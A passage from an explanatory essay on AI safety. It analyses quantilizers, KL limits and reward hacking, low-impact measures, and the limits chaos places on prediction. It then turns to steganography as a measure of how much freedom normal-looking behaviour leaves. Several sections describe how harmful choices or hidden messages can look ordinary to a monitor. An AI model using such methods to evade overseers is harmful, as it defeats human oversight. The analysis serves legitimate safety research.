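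The bound fails more badly when harm depends on a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and humans take each one 1% of the time. They complete the sequence once in a million attempts. If each step scores highest at its point in the sequence, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three every time, and the disaster becomes certain. This makes each step 100 times as likely as normal and the whole sequence a million times as likely. Over n decisions, the ceiling on this increase rises from 1/q to 1/qⁿ.

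The same is true of the wrongdoer who made 20 choices between equally common options, taking the more harmful one each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose the same way if its score were harm. Each choice makes the option taken twice as likely as usual, so the whole path becomes about a million times as likely.

One reply to Altair's question makes the same point about useful work: an agent that takes 100 actions in a row at the 99th percentile is not following a 99th-percentile policy. If the steps were independent, a person would have a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of doing that well at every step. The agent soon reaches situations that no human record covers, where the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

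Applying the rule once, to whole sequences of actions, restores the bound. The agent picks at random from the best fraction q of complete plans, each of which covers what to do in every circumstance. No sequence can then become more than 1/q times as likely. If the person with 20 choices followed this rule with q = 0.5, the chance of a disaster would rise from one in 100,000 to at most one in 50,000.

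Keeping the agent safe in this way also makes it less capable. A factor of 100 allows about 6.6 bits of selection, enough to fully control fewer than seven choices between two equally likely options, whether the plan covers an hour or a year. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) describes the simplest way to build such an agent, which is to draw many plans from a model of human behaviour and keep the best. Each extra bit of selection then doubles the number of plans to draw. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to plain imitation, because whatever makes the agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

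### Why a limit on average evidence is weaker

A limit on KL divergence also keeps an agent close to a base distribution, but it gives much less protection against rare disasters. Suppose the agent's KL divergence from the base distribution is at most K nats, and that a disaster has probability p under the base distribution and α under the agent. An observer who learns only whether the disaster happened has less information than one who sees everything, so the evidence from that one fact cannot average more than K:

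α ln(α/p) + (1−α) ln((1−α)/(1−p)) ≤ K

The left side equals α ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. That entropy is at most ln 2. It follows that α ln(1/p) can be no more than K + ln 2, or

α ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

With K = 1 and a one-in-a-million disaster, this comes to 1.69/13.8, or about 12%. (Solving the first inequality exactly gives about 9.5%, so the simpler formula is not far off.) A quantilizer with q = 0.37 also stays within 1 nat of its base distribution, but it limits the probability of the same disaster to 2.7 in a million.

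The table compares the ceilings. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats, so the second and third columns allow the same amount of average evidence.

| Chance of disaster under the base distribution | Ceiling for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Ceiling under a KL limit of 4.6 nats | Ceiling under a KL limit of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 77% | 25% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% | 12% |
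| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 26% | 8% |

The quantilizer's limit applies to every action, whereas KL divergence is an average, so an agent under a KL limit can behave normally nearly all the time and use all its permitted divergence on rare occasions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) estimates that raising a rare event's probability from p to α uses about α ln(α/p) nats. Giving a one-in-a-million disaster a 1% chance therefore uses less than 0.1 nats. The 20-nat limit in the silent-teacher experiment would be enough to make certain any event with a base probability above about two in a billion.

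Making the disaster rarer in normal life hardly helps either. Under a limit of 1 nat, making it a thousand times rarer lowers its maximum probability only from 12% to 8%.

### When a few outcomes outweigh the rest

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL limit can fail even when it is very close to zero. They prove that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, meaning its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, an agent can raise the quantity's average arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

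Suppose a quantity exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³. Values above 1,000 then normally occur once in a billion times. An agent that makes them occur 1% of the time adds at least 10 to the average and uses about 0.16 nats. It can also add at least 10 by making values above a million occur once in 100,000 times, which uses only 0.0003 nats. The agent therefore leaves less evidence when it gets the same increase from larger, rarer values. If the probability fell exponentially instead, as e⁻ᵗ, both changes would use about 10 nats.

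Kwa and colleagues were writing about training rewards, where a reward model's score is the true usefulness of an answer plus some error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can get a huge average score from a few answers with enormous errors while being no more useful than the base policy it started from. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name slightly overstates the result, since the system need not be worse than the base policy.

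But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, and the harm from epidemics and wars may well be heavy-tailed. If it is, a KL limit does not bound average harm. A quantilizer's 1/q bound still holds, because its proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution except that the average harm under it is finite.

Heavy-tailed errors would still make the quantilizer less useful. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above some threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If errors are independent of usefulness and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average usefulness back to where it started, because the highest scores come from errors alone. If usefulness and errors are independent and both light-tailed, weakening a KL penalty lets average usefulness grow without limit, provided usefulness has no upper bound.

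To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly like bell curves, which are light-tailed. They also searched directly for sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, too little to justify diverging from the chat model by 13.35 nats.

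These results are reassuring about those two models, which are small by present standards, but less so about rewards that depend on real-world outcomes, such as profit, the natural reward for a trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but as Kwa and colleagues note, the agent would then have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. They also doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice.

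### Hidden harms, hidden benefits and three games

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. Carey examined how far the theory extends, then tried an approximate quantilizer in three simulated games.

Carey splits an agent's true performance into a score the designer wrote down and an implicit part the designer left out. Suppose the implicit part can only subtract points, and human demonstrators lose k points to it on average. A quantilizer then loses at most k/q points to it. With k = 1, reducing q from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the worst-case hidden loss from 2 points to 10, so the change improves the guarantee only if it adds more than 8 points to the written score.

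The guarantee weakens if the hidden part can be positive as well as negative. Suppose half of what the demonstrators do brings a hidden benefit of 100 points and the other half a hidden loss of 100. The average is zero, so the demonstrators look harmless. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the harmful half and lose 100 points on average. Carey proves that quantilizing still gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have a known ceiling, although the guarantee gets worse as the ceiling rises. If neither the benefits nor the losses have a limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

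This is a problem for agents that act in the open world, where ordinary actions can do a lot of unnoticed good. The bound on harm still holds, because harm could not be negative in the earlier derivation. But an agent could stay within that bound and still leave people worse off by not doing the helpful things that humans do without thinking.

In each of Carey's games, an agent that maximized the written score did badly by the designer's real standard:

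| Game | What the designer wanted | What the score measured | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Hop forward without falling | Forward lean | Leaned over and fell |
| Video Pinball | Score well by normal play | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey built the quantilizers by training them to imitate only the human recordings with the best written scores. They did better than the maximizers in all three games. Compared with agents that imitated all the recordings, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in Hopper and those with larger q did about the same, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

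The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the trick with the bumpers could only count against the player. The guarantee applies to exact quantilizers, though, and these agents had to learn from a limited number of recordings (380 for pinball). The experiments therefore support quantilizing as a way to avoid a maximizer's worst behaviour, but they give only weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

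### Where a safe base distribution would come from

A quantilizer multiplies the risk already present in its base distribution, so that risk has to be very small. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. Accepting more risk seems to improve performance, but the danger grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

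The obvious source of ordinary actions is a model trained on human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses asking a language model to write what a good person would do to accomplish a task. The model might instead write what someone who only believes they are good would do. As q, the fraction of top-ranked actions the agent samples from, shrinks, the agent reaches less likely parts of the distribution and might even find a deceptive AI system posing as a brilliant biologist. One commenter thought an unsafe training distribution was a more important weakness than the loss of safety from selection.

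Quantilizing also magnifies the errors in learned models that Cohen and colleagues pointed out. In the example of the button that careful humans never press, the imitator assigned a 0.5% probability to pressing it. If pressing the button scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 presses it half the time and one with q = 0.005 always presses it, even though both stay within the bound relative to the imitator.

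Even a perfect model of careful people may not help with very ambitious tasks. Thomas Kwa, in *The murderous shortcut* (2024), supposes that most plans that would achieve a goal such as curing cancer are unsafe. If one human plan in a million would work, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, meaning it samples only from the top millionth of plans. It then chooses almost entirely among successful plans, most of which are unsafe, and the bound allows up to a million times the harm expected from human plans. Quantilizing works best for tasks that people already do fairly well.

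### Limiting changes to the world

Armstrong and Levinstein put the limit on the state of the world instead of on the agent's actions. Their AI system maximizes u − μR, where u is its score on the task, R is a measure of its impact and μ sets how much impact counts. The score has an upper limit, so no amount of success can make up for an unlimited penalty. To measure impact, the system compares the future with one in which it never came on. (To make that a real possibility, the signal that starts it passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.)

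One version of R uses billions of unrelated facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The system estimates the probability of each combination of values if it is switched on and if it is switched off, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities. The hope is that nobody could gain great power without changing some of these facts. But every exact combination of billions of values is extremely improbable, so the largest difference may be tiny even between two very different futures. Total variation distance avoids this problem by comparing sets of combinations as well as single ones.

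In another proposal, under the heading "Undetectable means unimpactful?", Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI system would have a low impact if an ideal reasoner could not tell from the state of the world, perhaps 50 years later, whether the system had ever been on. They compare this to a possible inhabitant of nineteenth-century London. If someone with all the evidence available today could not tell whether this person had ever lived, the person probably had very little impact.

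A perfect reasoner with complete data might always be able to tell two hypotheses apart, so one proposal is to measure how much data it would need. The reasoner receives a growing random sample of facts about the future until they are, on average, more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A small sample would expose a system that reshaped the world, because it would leave traces everywhere, while detecting a system that changed little would require a large sample.

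This test is much harder to pass than a monitor, because it covers the system's effects as well as its actions, and the observer can see facts that no monitor had at the time. It still allows some important changes. If the system turns one evenly balanced election into a certain win for Alice, the result is only twice as probable with the system on as with it off. If the results are the only trace, three such elections give a factor of eight, which is still below the threshold of ten, and a fourth raises it to sixteen. Armstrong and Levinstein call their threshold somewhat arbitrary, but a lower one would have a similar problem, since a single close election can matter a great deal.

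They themselves are unsure whether the system can be made useful. Designers could start with a very high μ, at which the system does nothing, and gradually reduce it. But the system might do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous at the next one. People may also notice and discuss anything the system does, which could influence later AI development and economic policy. There may then be no value of μ at which the system is useful and still has a low impact.

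Armstrong and Levinstein consider making exceptions for desired effects. If a system picks one stock out of a thousand, a random pick would be the best performer one time in 1,000. The designers could allow the system to make that success likely, as long as the rest of the world looks as it would have after a lucky random pick. They call this a "probability pump". Much like quantilizing with q = 1/1,000, it makes a good outcome that could have happened anyway up to 1,000 times as likely. Exempting the whole content of the system's messages would be riskier, since the messages could then do any amount of damage.

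The system also calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, so changing how it makes those estimates could change what counts as impact. Several low-impact systems could together have a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch, and warn that patching an idea stops "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

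### Which kind of ordinary the bounds require

The undetectability test compares whole futures, and the quantilizer's bound also depends on the situation as well as the action. To limit harm, the inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q has to hold in each situation the agent might face, including any facts that only the agent can see. A quantilizer that chooses among whole plans meets this condition even if it knows more than any human, provided it draws on the plans people would follow in the same situation. It can use its knowledge to rank those plans, but it can't choose any plan with more than 1/q times the probability that people would choose it in that situation.

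A monitor cannot check this by counting actions. Comparing only the days on which the foresighted and random traders buy gives a ratio of 1. Including the prices raises the ratio to about a million after 20 days, and a bound that allows a millionfold increase is useful only against the rarest disasters.

The bounds on harm hold if behaviour is ordinary for its context and the base distribution is safe. Behaviour that is ordinary only when considered apart from its context does not guarantee them.

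## How far the effects of small choices can be predicted

The examples of the cook, the foresighted trader and the person with 20 choices all assumed that these people could foresee the effects of their small acts. A real wrongdoer would need a way to predict those effects. If nobody can tell where ordinary-looking choices will lead, nobody can use them to cause a disaster deliberately, however many there are. The main reason to doubt that anyone could make such predictions is chaos, the rapid growth of small uncertainties into large ones.

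### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a simplified game of pinball to explain the problem. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

If the ball is off target by a small distance d, it strikes a slightly different point on the disk's curved side, where the surface faces a direction that differs by an angle of at least d/R. The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it came in, which doubles the error in its direction. By the time it reaches the next disk, it is off target by at least

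2L/R × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about five, and 12 bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Better equipment extends the prediction only a little. Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict three or four bounces, and making the placement a million times more precise would add fewer than nine. Quantum mechanics limits further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

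Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. They imagine a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could calculate a ball's path perfectly, but it would have to start from measurements, which always contain some error. In a chaotic system, predicting each further step requires measurements several times more precise than the step before.

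AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses a story that sometimes comes up in discussions of advanced AI. A confined AI system says something to a person, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that is too complicated for any human to follow and ends with machines that can kill everyone. AI Impacts considers the plan ridiculous for any intelligence, because some link in the chain will depend on something chaotic.

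That seems right for a chain with so many links, but it is less clear for short chains that run mainly through people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and when they do, the uncertainty typically becomes severe in less than a second. But they can also behave quite regularly, and Heninger and Johnson say that nobody knows how much the chaos affects what a whole person does. Some human behaviour is obviously predictable. Neither a cook nor a spouse needs to simulate a voter's neurons to predict whether biscuits will annoy the voter.

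Heninger and Johnson also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next March, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in March. Such statistics are enough for planning a holiday, but they are much less useful to someone who needs a particular small act to have a particular result.

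### A storm that depends on a wingbeat

Suppose a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil and a tornado strikes Texas a month later. If the weather is chaotic in the standard mathematical sense, the tornado almost certainly wouldn't have happened had the butterfly stayed still and everything else been the same. But the flap didn't make a tornado any more likely. The philosopher Brett Park (2025) points out in *Causation Beyond Manipulation* that the popular saying that a butterfly in Brazil can cause a tornado in Texas doesn't distinguish between the tornado depending on the flap and the flap making a tornado more likely.

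The explanation is that chaotic systems mix, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. Wherever the drop goes in, the ink ends up spread through the whole glass. In the same way, any range of similar starting conditions eventually spreads over everything the weather can do. If A is an event now and B is an event at a later time t, then as t grows,

P(B at time t | A now) → P(B)

A butterfly can flap its wings in a huge number of slightly different ways. A tiny proportion of them lead to a particular tornado, and so does the same proportion of the ways of staying still. Whether the butterfly flaps can therefore change whether the tornado happens, but it doesn't make the tornado more or less likely. Park shows that this holds even if the rest of the atmosphere is in one exact, fixed state.

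A smaller example with the same structure is a game in which 20 people each put a coin on a table, heads or tails up as they like. Alice wins a prize if the number of heads is odd, and Bob wins if it is even. Turning over any one coin changes the winner. But if the other 19 people choose at random, seeing one person's coin doesn't help anyone guess who won.

Someone who can see the other 19 coins before placing their own can decide who wins every time, and their coin still shows heads half the time. The result also depends on their coin in ordinary games, but they can't control it without knowing the other coins. A monitor that had analyzed thousands of ordinary games would have found no correlation between that person's coin and the result.

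But the predictions have to be extremely accurate. If the person guesses each of the other coins with 99% accuracy, their preferred winner gets the prize about 84% of the time. With 90% accuracy, that falls to 50.7%, which is hardly better than not looking. Most real situations require less accuracy than this game, but predicting the weather a month ahead requires much more. Park thinks that using the butterfly would require "god-like" powers of both prediction and control, since someone would have to choose the exact flap. Even tiny outside disturbances would then spoil the plan. He cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation for two colliding oxygen atoms, in which the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe noticeably changes their motion by the 56th collision.

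Park's result weakens the earlier argument about 20 choices between replying early and replying late. That argument depended on each of the million paths having a single outcome, which the person could look up in advance. If the outcome also depends on exactly how each reply is sent, and on countless other details, then each path has many possible outcomes. Over a long enough period in a chaotic setting, all the paths lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so no path is worse than another.

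### Whether butterflies matter at all

Scientists disagree about whether anything as small as a wingbeat can affect a storm. The question comes from a 1972 talk by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose simple model of the atmosphere had helped to found chaos theory nine years earlier. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, argues that Lorenz had in mind a stricter limit on prediction than the chaos of pinball. A pinball player can always predict another bounce by measuring more precisely, at least until quantum effects make that impossible. Lorenz suspected that weather forecasts would soon reach a limit that even perfect instruments could not extend.

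The reason is that small things become unpredictable faster than large ones. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days, but errors in individual clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds sooner still. Suppose a computer model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of its grid squares might add half as much again, the next halving a quarter, and so on. An infinitely detailed model would then reach only

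7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit. He connects this question to whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

*Butterfly effects* (Pielke, Shen and Zeng, 2024), a letter responding to Palmer, rejects the idea that a butterfly could cause a distant tornado. Their longer article, excerpted in *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?*, explains that friction within the air quickly turns very small movements into heat. This effect dominates at scales of about 0.1 to 10 mm, and a wingbeat stirs the air on a scale close to 10 mm, so its energy becomes heat almost at once. They say that a thunderstorm in Brazil, however, could well affect the weather far away.

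Palmer replied that their reasoning was plausible but fell short of a proof. He cited *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024), which found that the random motion of molecules might be enough to randomise a large turbulent flow within a short time, but did not confirm this for the full equations of fluid motion. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) also concluded that any account of predictability in turbulence has to include thermal noise. Researchers still disagree. Campbell (2025), in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*, quotes Pielke's answer to the tornado question as "a categorical NO", while Shen says that nobody has proved or disproved it.

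A butterfly's wingbeat would be useless to someone who wanted to steer a storm. If Pielke and colleagues are right, its effect dies out. If Palmer is right, the storm may depend on the wingbeat, but it also depends on the motion of individual molecules, which nobody can track. Most human acts, such as heating a building or starting a fire, are far larger than the scale in dispute, so they can certainly affect later weather. Their use for controlling the weather is limited by how far ahead anyone can forecast.

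The usual two-week limit on useful weather forecasts may be too low. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes how researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts, which then stayed useful for at least 33 days. However, these were forecasts of past weather, and the researchers used records of that weather to make the adjustments. The same starting conditions led to a smaller improvement in a different AI weather model, which suggests that some of the adjustments had only corrected faults in the first model. The result is good evidence that better starting conditions exist, but it doesn't show how to find them before the weather happens.

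AI weather models can also underestimate how fast small differences grow. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts from almost identical starting points, a thousand times closer together than normal measurement errors would put them. The differences grew rapidly in physics-based models but not in the AI model. A planner who used such a model to predict the effects of a very small act might get a confident but quite mistaken answer.

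### Steering by repeated correction

An agent that can keep acting might control a chaotic system with forecasts much shorter than the period over which it wants control. A driver steers a car similarly, by looking a little way ahead, turning the wheel slightly, and looking again.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested this on Lorenz's 1963 model, which has only three variables. The model's state loops around one of two regions, which look like a butterfly's wings when plotted, and jumps between them at irregular intervals. A loop takes about 75 time steps, and the state jumps after 2.3 loops on average. They aimed to keep the state on one wing.

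The controller's only information about the state was a set of measurements with random errors, received every eight steps. From each set it ran three forecasts covering about the next four loops. If any forecast showed a jump to the other wing, the controller gave the system a small push at each of the next seven steps. It chose the direction by comparing forecasts with a jump to forecasts without one. Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 8,000 steps for each size of push and counted those in which the state never changed wings.

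| Size of each push | Trials that stayed on one wing |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |

The typical measurement error was about 1.4, so pushes of 0.05 were far too small to show up in any one measurement. Forecasts covering four loops were enough to keep control for more than 100 loops, but control rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than about two and a half. Pushes in random directions were ineffective.

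This is the best reply to the argument from pinball, and it has held up in somewhat harder tests. In *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2026) added random noise to the movement of the Lorenz model itself. They kept it on one wing for 2,000 steps by intervening at 201 of them, and nearly all of the interventions used less than 0.03% of the system's energy. Energy is proportional to the square of size, so a push with 0.03% of the energy is about 1.7% as large as the state it acts on. The largest of these pushes were roughly ten times as large as the 0.05 that was enough for Miyoshi and Sun.

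The real atmosphere has far more than three variables. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Their controller could make a new correction every hour for three days, using forecasts only one hour ahead. It weakened the storm by removing water vapour from the air near the sea surface, about 250 km from the centre. According to the University of Tokyo (2026), this raised the pressure at the centre by about 3 hPa and slowed the strongest winds by around 5 m/s.

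The corrections covered a much smaller area than earlier proposals, possibly less than 1,000 km² at a time instead of about 100,000. But they were equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea there by a quarter to a half, which no one could pass off as ordinary behaviour, and in the version that intervened least the storm didn't weaken. Project STORMFURY, which seeded real hurricanes from 1962 to 1981, never produced a confirmed effect. Even after further progress in simulations, Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control*, describe influence over extreme weather as "far from operational practice".

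Repeated correction also makes it harder to go unnoticed. Many of the pushes in Miyoshi and Sun's experiment failed to prevent a jump in the forecast period, but when they left those pushes out, control became much worse. The controller couldn't wait for the one moment that mattered. A person steering events would likewise have to keep acting, and each choice would depend on what had just happened. A monitor that could see both the choices and the events would therefore gain evidence at every step, as with the foresighted trader.

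### Staying where the world is predictable

Good pinball players score far more than bad ones, which suggests that the game is partly predictable. Heninger attributes the difference to professionals avoiding the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them, and repeat the shot. An AI system could play the same way, with faster reactions.

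Much of human life is predictable, like the ramp. Salaries arrive on fixed dates, courts reject late filings, and most people open an urgent message from their manager. People arrange things this way so that others can rely on them. Someone who wants to cause harm could use these regularities instead of the weather, and the limits chaos puts on prediction would hardly matter. Some disasters also don't require precise foresight. For example, someone who wants to start a run on a weak bank doesn't need to know which depositor will panic first.

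However, the regularity that makes an effect easy to use deliberately also makes it easier for others to recognise. In the coin game, a monitor's records showed no link between one person's coin and the winner, because the link changed with every arrangement of the other coins. But if late filings reliably lose court cases, the records will show it, and a supervisor will ask why someone keeps filing late. The most dangerous effects are probably those that are regular enough for one well-informed person to predict but depend on facts that nobody else has written down, such as a colleague always giving in when tired.

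Researchers disagree about how much an advantage in intelligence helps in such cases. AI Impacts discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term ones, where everyone relies on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a much more intelligent system. AI Impacts doubts this, because chief executives may also need other qualities, such as charm, and a more intelligent planner would have some advantage even in a chaotic setting. It adds that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

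### Other people make corrections too

In these simulations, nobody but the controller was trying to steer the system. In most human affairs, many people watch the same outcome and push it in different directions. Suppose someone's quiet favour in January would have gained Alice just enough votes to win an election in November. Bob's campaign can cancel that effect without discovering the favour, if it notices in September that Bob is slightly behind and spends more money in the right places.

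The person who acts later has an easier problem, because they can see most of what has already happened and their forecast has less time to go wrong. In the coin game, anyone who can see the table and places a coin after the predictor decides the winner instead. Many people in markets are in a similar position. AI Impacts notes that traders have a strong incentive to look for patterns and respond to them, so a pattern may disappear once people have found it.

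People can cancel a nudge in this way without a monitor or any suspicion of wrongdoing, but only if they care about the outcome, can see it changing, and have time to respond. Similarly, a thermostat corrects for an open window regardless of why it is open, but doesn't respond to a gas leak. Many people watch elections and prices closely, but there may be no one watching for the slow loss of a skill within an organisation or of trust between two colleagues.

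Just before an outcome becomes final, a wrongdoer needs only a short forecast and has few competitors left. The breakfast that swung an election, for example, worked on polling day, when Bob's campaign could no longer react. Last-minute choices are therefore more promising for a wrongdoer than the long, complicated chains of events in stories about superintelligence. A monitor also has a shorter period to watch closely, provided somebody knows in advance when the decisive moment will be.

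### What forecasting contests measure

Forecasting contests for people and AI systems test whether a forecaster can say how likely an event is, but a wrongdoer trying to steer events needs to know how much that likelihood changes if they do one thing instead of another. A forecaster who gives Alice a 50% chance in a close election may be right and still have no idea how a particular small action would change her chances. An AI system could therefore win a forecasting contest without ever having predicted the effects of its own actions. The two skills overlap, since both require a good understanding of how the world works, and fast progress in one is some reason to expect progress in the other.

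The second skill is also much harder to measure. Each election happens once, after only one of the two breakfasts, so nobody can check what the other would have led to. A tester would have to assign the two options at random across many similar cases. If one option raised the chance of some outcome from 50% to 51%, the tester would need about 20,000 cases of each option for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

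## What hidden messages show about the room inside normal behaviour

Foresight helps a wrongdoer only if they still have choices to make while behaving normally. The person who answered messages before or after lunch had 20 free choices a week only because the example made both options equally common. Real people have habits, which leave less freedom, and for most kinds of behaviour nobody knows how much freedom remains. The best measurements come from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside material that looks innocent. They are relevant here because someone with 20 free choices could use them either to steer events or to spell out a 20-bit message.

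### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other as long as he can read every letter, and he will put them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code. Encryption would hide what they wrote but reveal that they were using a code, so they need letters that look ordinary. This puzzle has been the standard way to describe steganography ever since.

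Simmons's own solution used the extra digits that prove a letter is genuine. His later paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that each bit of hidden message took away one bit of the prisoners' protection against forgery, which they also wanted.

### When no test can succeed

Simmons's puzzle didn't define what it means for a letter to pass as ordinary. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper first presented in 1998, supplied a definition by treating the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden reads a message and has to decide whether it came from C, the distribution of innocent messages, or S, the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. A system is ε-secure if

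KL(C‖S) ≤ ε

so ε caps the average evidence that an innocent message gives of its innocence. If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical, and the warden does no better by reading the message than by guessing.

A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner has at least a 2^−ε chance of missing a hidden message, with ε in bits. If ε is 0.01, this warden misses at least 99.3% of hidden messages when judging them one at a time. But ε adds up over independent messages. If a prisoner hides something in each of 1,000 letters and the warden judges them together, the total is 10 bits, and the minimum chance of failing to detect the hiding falls to about one in 1,000.

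A tiny change can still be obvious by this measure. In one of Cachin's examples, innocent messages are random bit strings with an even number of ones, while messages that carry a secret have an odd number. Hiding the secret changes at most two bits, however long the string is, but a warden who counts the ones can always tell which messages carry a secret, and the divergence is infinite.

Cachin also allows for outside events, such as the news or the local weather, that affect what prisoners would normally write. A letter then has to be ordinary given those events, so a complaint about the rain would stand out in a dry week. However, this version of the definition assumes the warden knows about the same events as the prisoners.

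The definition is useful only if its description of normal behaviour is accurate. Well-encrypted messages look exactly like random bits, so the definition counts them as perfectly secure if innocent messages are assumed to be random bits too. But Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits.

### Secrecy without a formula for normal

Nobody can write down the exact distribution of normal letters or emails. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) showed that in principle a sender hiding a message in one doesn't have to, as long as they can draw examples from the distribution. It proved that secure steganography exists if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, but ordinary secret-key encryption also depends on them, so cryptographers generally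 assume they do.

"Secure" here is a slightly weaker condition than Cachin's zero. A warden with unlimited computing power might still detect the messages, but one with a realistic amount does almost no better than guessing, even after studying many normal messages and choosing what the prisoners hide.

The proof depends on three assumptions. The prisoners must share a secret key that the warden doesn't have. Their normal messages must be unpredictable enough that, whatever they have written so far, every possible next piece has a probability below one half. The sender also needs a perfect source of normal messages, one that can return to any point in a conversation and supply independent examples of what might come next.

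People are poor sources of this kind because someone who had to write ten alternative replies to the same letter would remember the earlier ones while writing the later ones. Hopper and colleagues call the source the weakest point of all their constructions and warn that a real warden would exploit its flaws. Their theorem therefore shows that cryptography is no obstacle to conveying a hidden message while behaving normally, but the difficulty of knowing what normal behaviour is remains.

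### The square-root law

A sender who is slightly wrong about what normal material looks like leaves a slight trace in everything they send. Under the square-root law, the amount such a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the material available. With 100 times as many photographs, they can hide a message only ten times as long at the same risk of detection. The law was first proved in 2006, according to *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010).

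The simplest version of the theorem treats a picture as n independent dots, each black or white. A dot is white with probability p if the sender leaves it alone and q if it carries part of the message. These probabilities differ because the sender's model of normal is imperfect. A message that uses m dots changes the expected number of white dots by m(q − p). That number also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The message is easy to detect when it changes the number by much more than chance does, so the risk of detection depends on the ratio of m to √n.

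Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.6 and the picture has a million dots. Chance typically moves the count of white dots by about 500, and a message that uses 5,000 dots also moves it by 500. In a picture with 100 million dots, chance moves the count by about 5,000, so the message can use 50,000 dots at the same risk. A sender who still used 0.5% of the dots would use 500,000 and shift the count by ten standard deviations, which any warden who counted would notice.

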